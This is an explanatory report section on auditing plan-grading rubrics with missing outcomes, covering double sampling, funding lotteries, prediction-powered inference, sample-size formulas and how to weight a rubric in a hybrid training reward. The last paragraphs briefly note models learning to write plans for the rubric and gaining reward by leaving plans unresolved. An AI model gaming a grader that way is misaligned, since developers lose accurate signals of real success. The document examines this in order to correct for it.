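Most audits will be missing outcomes for several reasons, so a single correction is unlikely to be enough. An auditor might weight for adoption, model the delays among adopted plans, and put bounds on results that teams never reported. This is possible only if the records show why each plan's outcome is missing.

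| Why the outcome is missing | Methods that can help | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopted the plan, for recorded reasons | Weighting, doubly robust estimation; Thorndike's correction if only the score mattered | Every kind of plan had some chance of adoption; for Thorndike's correction, the same straight line and scatter hold below the cutoff |
| Nobody adopted the plan, partly for unrecorded reasons | Contraction, instrumental variables, Heckman's model | Funders receive plans at random, or some variable affects resolution but not success |
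| The plan is still running | Cumulative incidence, Chapelle's model, early milestones | New plans develop like old ones, and follow-up is long enough or the assumed delay curve is right |
| The team finished but nobody reported or traced the result | Weighting if recorded facts explain the gap; otherwise Heckman's model or bounds | The recorded facts are sufficient, or the auditor can defend a limit on selective reporting |
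| The team abandoned the plan | Failure as a competing event if abandonment counts as failure; otherwise expert guesses or bounds | The auditor defined Y in advance, and any guesses proved accurate on resolved plans |
| Nobody knows why | Worst-case bounds | Nothing about the missing outcomes |

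## Designs that choose which outcomes get resolved

Every correction for missing outcomes depends on an assumption about why they are missing, except worst-case bounds, which are often too wide to support firm conclusions. Auditors can avoid that assumption by randomly selecting which missing outcomes to establish. They then know each plan's chance of selection because they set it.

### Why a known probability helps

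Weighting failed on the 1,600 plans because successes and failures had different chances of resolving, which the records didn't show.

Suppose the auditor now picks one in ten of the unresolved plans at random and finds out how each turned out. Successes and failures have the same chance of being picked, so each picked plan can represent ten unresolved ones, whatever the reason for the gaps in the records.

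*Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026) explains that when outcomes are missing not at random, error rates are essentially impossible to guarantee without this kind of information.

### Following up a random sample

Statisticians call this design double sampling. It goes back to a 1946 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz, which Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys*, summarise. A survey office posts questionnaires, waits, and then sends interviewers to a random sample of the people who haven't replied. For plans, the estimate is:

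estimated success rate = (resolved successes + (m/k) × successes in the follow-up sample) / N

Here N is the number of plans, m is the number unresolved and k is the size of the follow-up sample. Of the 400 plans with item B only, 20 are resolved successes and 220 are unresolved. If the auditor draws 22 of the 220 at random, about 18 will be successes. The estimate is then (20 + 10 × 18)/400, or 50%, which is the true rate, whereas the resolved plans alone gave 11%.

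A real draw might contain 17 or 19 successes, and each additional success raises the estimate by 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 42% to 58%, compared with worst-case bounds of 5% to 60% before the follow-up.

Following up only one in ten of all 620 unresolved plans, or 62 plans, would also correct the rubric weights. A weighted regression would give odds ratios of about 1 for item A (interval roughly 0.7 to 1.5) and about 3 for item B (roughly 2.0 to 4.5). These estimates would be precise enough to show that item B helps.

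The follow-up sample also tests whether outcomes were missing at random. *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* points out that data from respondents alone can't test this. In the example, 11% of the resolved plans with only B succeeded, compared with about 82% in the follow-up sample, so outcomes were clearly not missing at random.

Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up sample responds, which Neusy and colleagues consider unrealistic today. Each plan in the sample represents ten, so if the auditor failed to trace two of the 22, the worst-case bounds would be five points wide, still much narrower than 55 points. In simulations based on business surveys, Neusy and colleagues found that the best way to use a fixed budget was to draw roughly the smallest sample that would spend it all and call each business until it answered or refused. By the same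 reasoning, an auditor should keep contacting 22 teams until each answers or refuses rather than send 200 teams one email each.

High response rates are possible even among people who did not answer a survey the first time. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* describes a survey with response rates of 27% and 39% in two states. The researchers then drew 1,300 of the non-respondents at random, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from more than 90% of them. An auditor could also pay teams to answer a single question about whether the plan met its goal.

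Three practical rules follow from this literature:

- The second attempt should use a different method from the first. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) warns that the same method may miss the same people again. If the auditor first searched publications, the follow-up could use phone calls or inspect the project's files.
- No group of unresolved plans can have a zero chance of selection. If the auditor leaves out companies because they rarely talk, the sample contains no information about their plans.
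- The first search has to close before the draw. Neusy and colleagues note that late responses otherwise make an unbiased estimate hard to obtain without a statistical model.

### When the outcome lies in the future

Follow-up can recover only outcomes that already exist. If all 220 plans are still running, the 18 successes haven't happened yet.

*Deductive semiparametric estimation in Double-Sampling Designs with application to PEPFAR* (2019) distinguishes outcomes that are missing because patients dropped out of an HIV treatment programme from outcomes that are missing because too little time has passed. Staff search for a random sample of the dropouts and establish whether each is alive at the time. Finding a patient alive two years after enrolment doesn't show whether that patient will survive to five years.

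Calling the teams on running projects is still useful, because the auditor can learn which projects have been quietly abandoned. The auditor can also sample the 22 plans now and follow them until they finish, which gives an unbiased answer but takes longer. Paying those teams to finish sooner would shorten the wait, but the extra money might change how the plans turn out.

### Adopting some low-scoring plans at random

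A plan that nobody adopts has no outcome to follow up, so the funder has to carry out some of the plans it would normally reject, as in the earlier example where it adopted a random 11 of the 110 plans that failed the rubric. Si and colleagues did this for a whole experiment by randomly assigning ideas to researchers.

Many research funders already use lotteries, but rarely for low-scoring proposals. Most set a minimum quality threshold and choose at random among the proposals above it, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025). The Swiss National Science Foundation funds the best proposals outright and holds a lottery for those too close to the funding line to separate, as described in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021).

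These lotteries help an auditor because an official's private impressions can't affect which plans in the lottery group go ahead. But the lotteries leave the rubric untested on the proposals it scores lowest. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes making the chance of selection change gradually with review scores, partly because changing one review by one point can shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3 under existing designs. If such a design gave every proposal some chance of selection, auditors could also test the rubric across the whole range of scores.

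Running low-scoring plans instead of plans that passed the rubric loses more successes when the rubric is better, and none when it is worthless. In the earlier example, four of the 11 low-scoring plans succeeded. Eleven plans that passed would have produced about seven successes, so the test lost about three.

Costs can be much higher in practice. Monedo, the lender in the study by Kozodoi and colleagues, had about 530 more bad loans among its 1,967 random approvals than it would have had at its usual default rate. Each of these lost the company money and probably caused the borrower hardship.

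Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder with a complete probability model of its proposals cannot increase the expected value of its choices by randomising. But that result covers a single round and leaves out what the funder learns for the next one. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) studies decisions in which only accepted cases reveal their outcomes. He finds that in one setting the best policy keeps some chance of acceptance whatever the current evidence.

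Some methods explore more selectively. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) compared two algorithms for choosing whom to interview at a large company. One picked the applicants most likely to be hired, and the other gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were uncertain. An estimated 32% of the first algorithm's choices and 27% of the second's would be hired, compared with 10% of human screeners' choices. Exploration therefore lowered the estimated hiring rate by about five percentage points but left it well above the human screeners' rate, although the estimates rely on assumptions about applicants nobody interviewed.

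An algorithm that always picks the most promising uncertain cases doesn't give the others a known chance of selection, so it can improve a rubric without testing it fairly. A funder can both improve and test the rubric by setting aside a few places for a lottery. Officials have to accept whatever the lottery picks, because vetoes would let them select cases for unrecorded reasons again.

Nobody should adopt a plan that is dangerous or fails an ethical requirement just to test a rubric. A funder can exclude such plans before the draw, but the audit then applies only to the remaining plans. Where a poor plan could hurt patients or the public, a funder may be able to justify no more than a computer experiment or a small pilot.

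### Fixed-horizon cohorts

In a fixed-horizon cohort, the auditor enrols every plan that starts within a set period, such as the first half of 2027, and follows each for the same length of time. Y is success within that time, as in the earlier fixed-time definition. The auditor then follows up a random sample of the plans that have no report by then.

The horizon determines what the audit measures. These are the true figures from the earlier example in which successes took longer than failures, especially for ambitious high-scored plans:

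| Success within | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scored plans | 3% | 15% | 48% | 60% |
| Low-scored plans | 8% | 20% | 36% | 40% |
| Odds ratio | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.6 | 2.25 |

The odds ratio still changes with time, but each value is now the correct answer to a specific question. An auditor can report the two-year result as soon as it is available, as long as nobody uses it to judge plans that need six years.

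### Prediction-powered inference

Establishing outcomes is expensive, and a rubric can sometimes make a small random sample go further. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine predictions for every case with known outcomes for a few. With rubric scores as the predictions:

estimated success rate = average S over all plans + average of (Y − S) in the random sample

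The second term measures the rubric's average error and corrects for it. With the weights fitted to the resolved plans, the rubric forecasts an average success rate of 17.6% across the 1,600 plans. In a random sample of 160, about 60 plans (37.5%) will succeed, so the average error is +19.9 points, and adding it to the forecast gives the correct rate, 37.5%. About 98 of the 160 will already have resolved, so the auditor has to establish only about 62 outcomes.

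Suppose the auditor saves effort by using the 980 plans that resolved early as the sample. The estimate stays at 17.6% because, as with doubly robust estimation, the forecasts' errors average zero among those plans.

In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure on data from 46,418 locations with known housing prices. They made expensive locations two, five or ten times as likely to enter the sample of known prices. Every version of the method they tried gave biased results, and so did an ordinary analysis of the known prices alone. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

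With a proper random sample of n plans out of a much larger number N, the 95% interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(Var(Y − S)/n + Var(S)/N)

The scores are therefore useful only if the errors, Y − S, vary less than the outcomes do. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 21 known outcomes to detect deforestation in the Amazon when they used predictions from satellite images, and 35 when they didn't. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed that the method's intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

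Plan rubrics will probably save much less. A calibrated score that has a correlation of 0.30 with outcomes reduces the variance by 9%, so 100 known outcomes are as informative as about 110 without the score. An uncalibrated score can increase the variance. In Diks and colleagues' spatial-biology data, the published averages imply that the variance of the errors was about 1.7 times that of the outcomes, so using the raw scores would require about 70% more known outcomes than ignoring them.

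*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying every score by a number λ between 0 and 1, which the method sets from the data. At λ = 0 it ignores the scores, and at λ = 1 it is the original method. For the spatial-biology scores, the best value would be about 0.2. Even this version may not help when few outcomes are known. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data, in which predictions help only if their correlation with outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of known outcomes. A rubric with a correlation of 0.10 would therefore need more than 102 known outcomes to improve the estimate.

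The plans used to set the rubric weights shouldn't also serve as the random sample. When Song and colleagues used the same cases for both, their 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time at worst.

### How many plans an audit needs

An audit of a rubric often comes down to comparing two success rates, such as those of plans that pass an item and plans that fail it. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs this many plans:

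n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and p is their average. Detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 25% takes about 58 plans per group, while detecting one between 50% and 40% takes about 388. Si and colleagues' participants needed 103 hours per project. At that rate, the first comparison would take almost 12,000 hours and the second about 80,000. Small differences are therefore practical to detect only where agents can carry out plans with few resources or where people would have carried them out anyway.

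These numbers assume complete outcomes from independent plans. Outcomes from a follow-up sample carry less information because each counts several times. In the example with item B only, the 180 resolved plans and 22 follow-ups together are about as informative as 100 fully observed plans.

The audit needs even more plans when their outcomes are correlated. Suppose the plans come in batches of ten, and all the plans in a batch have the same score and depend on the same funding. If outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the audit needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many plans. Including both high- and low-scoring plans in every batch avoids most of this increase.

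### What to fix beforehand and what to report

Many of the choices auditors make could make a rubric look more valid, so they should make those choices before any outcomes arrive. The first step is to seal the scores. Someone outside the project can hold them, along with the rubric and the exact version of the grader, until the outcomes are final. Sealing the scores also keeps them from influencing budgets or morale.

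Scoring old plans later with a newer model is a poor substitute, even if the model supposedly has no information from after the plan's date. Paleka and colleagues found that search engines return later material despite date limits. They also tested a version of GPT-4o whose stated knowledge cutoff was October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a presidential meeting that month, although it might have guessed.

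The auditor should also write down the rule for Y, including how to treat abandoned and heavily revised plans, and choose the horizons and the sampling method. The people who decide whether a plan succeeded shouldn't know its score. If they do, they may give a high-scoring plan the benefit of the doubt, which would make the rubric look valid.

A useful audit report would then include:

- the resolution rate in each band of scores, with the reasons for missing outcomes
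- the success rates, AUC and odds ratio at each horizon, with intervals, and the correlation within goals
- the selection probabilities and the share of the follow-up sample that the auditor managed to resolve
- the results from resolved plans alone, next to the corrected results
- worst-case bounds for whatever is still missing

For prediction-powered estimates, Song and colleagues also recommend describing where the predictions came from and comparing the results with those from an analysis that doesn't use the predictions. They warn that a narrower interval doesn't show that the predictions are accurate.

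### Setting the rubric's share in a hybrid reward

A hybrid reward normally gives an unresolved plan its full rubric score. Designers could use the validation results to set a smaller share of that score. This is a recommendation, and the research on prediction-powered inference doesn't test it because that work concerns estimates rather than training rewards.

The developer would take a random follow-up sample of unresolved plans and use it to calculate:

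reward for an unresolved plan = average Y + λ × (S − average S)

Both averages come from the follow-up sample, and λ is the slope of the line that best predicts Y from S in that sample. If the slope is negative or too uncertain to distinguish from zero, λ should be zero. The rubric then has no influence, so all unresolved plans get the same reward.

In the example with 1,600 plans, the fitted weights would get a share of zero because the score's slope among the unresolved plans is negative. Each unresolved plan would receive 0.68, the average outcome for that group.

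| Average reward | Neither item | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward with the fitted rubric | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Hybrid reward with λ = 0 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| True success rate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ignoring the rubric gives plans with item B higher rewards than plans without it, which is correct. The flat reward is imperfect because it still slightly favours item A.

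With a more informative rubric, the formula would mainly correct the scale. At the spatial-biology scores' λ of 0.22, a run scored 0.9 would receive about 0.15 instead of 0.9, so it would no longer gain much by staying unresolved. Those rubrics graded finished work, so the right λ for a plan rubric could well be lower.

If training compares several plans for the same goal, λ should come from differences between plans that share a goal. Items that limit how anyone may pursue a goal, such as ethical requirements, should stay in force whatever λ is.

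The developer would also have to repeat the follow-up as training continues. Goel and colleagues' grader became less reliable during training, and a λ measured on plans from before training may be much too high for plans a model has learned to write for the rubric.
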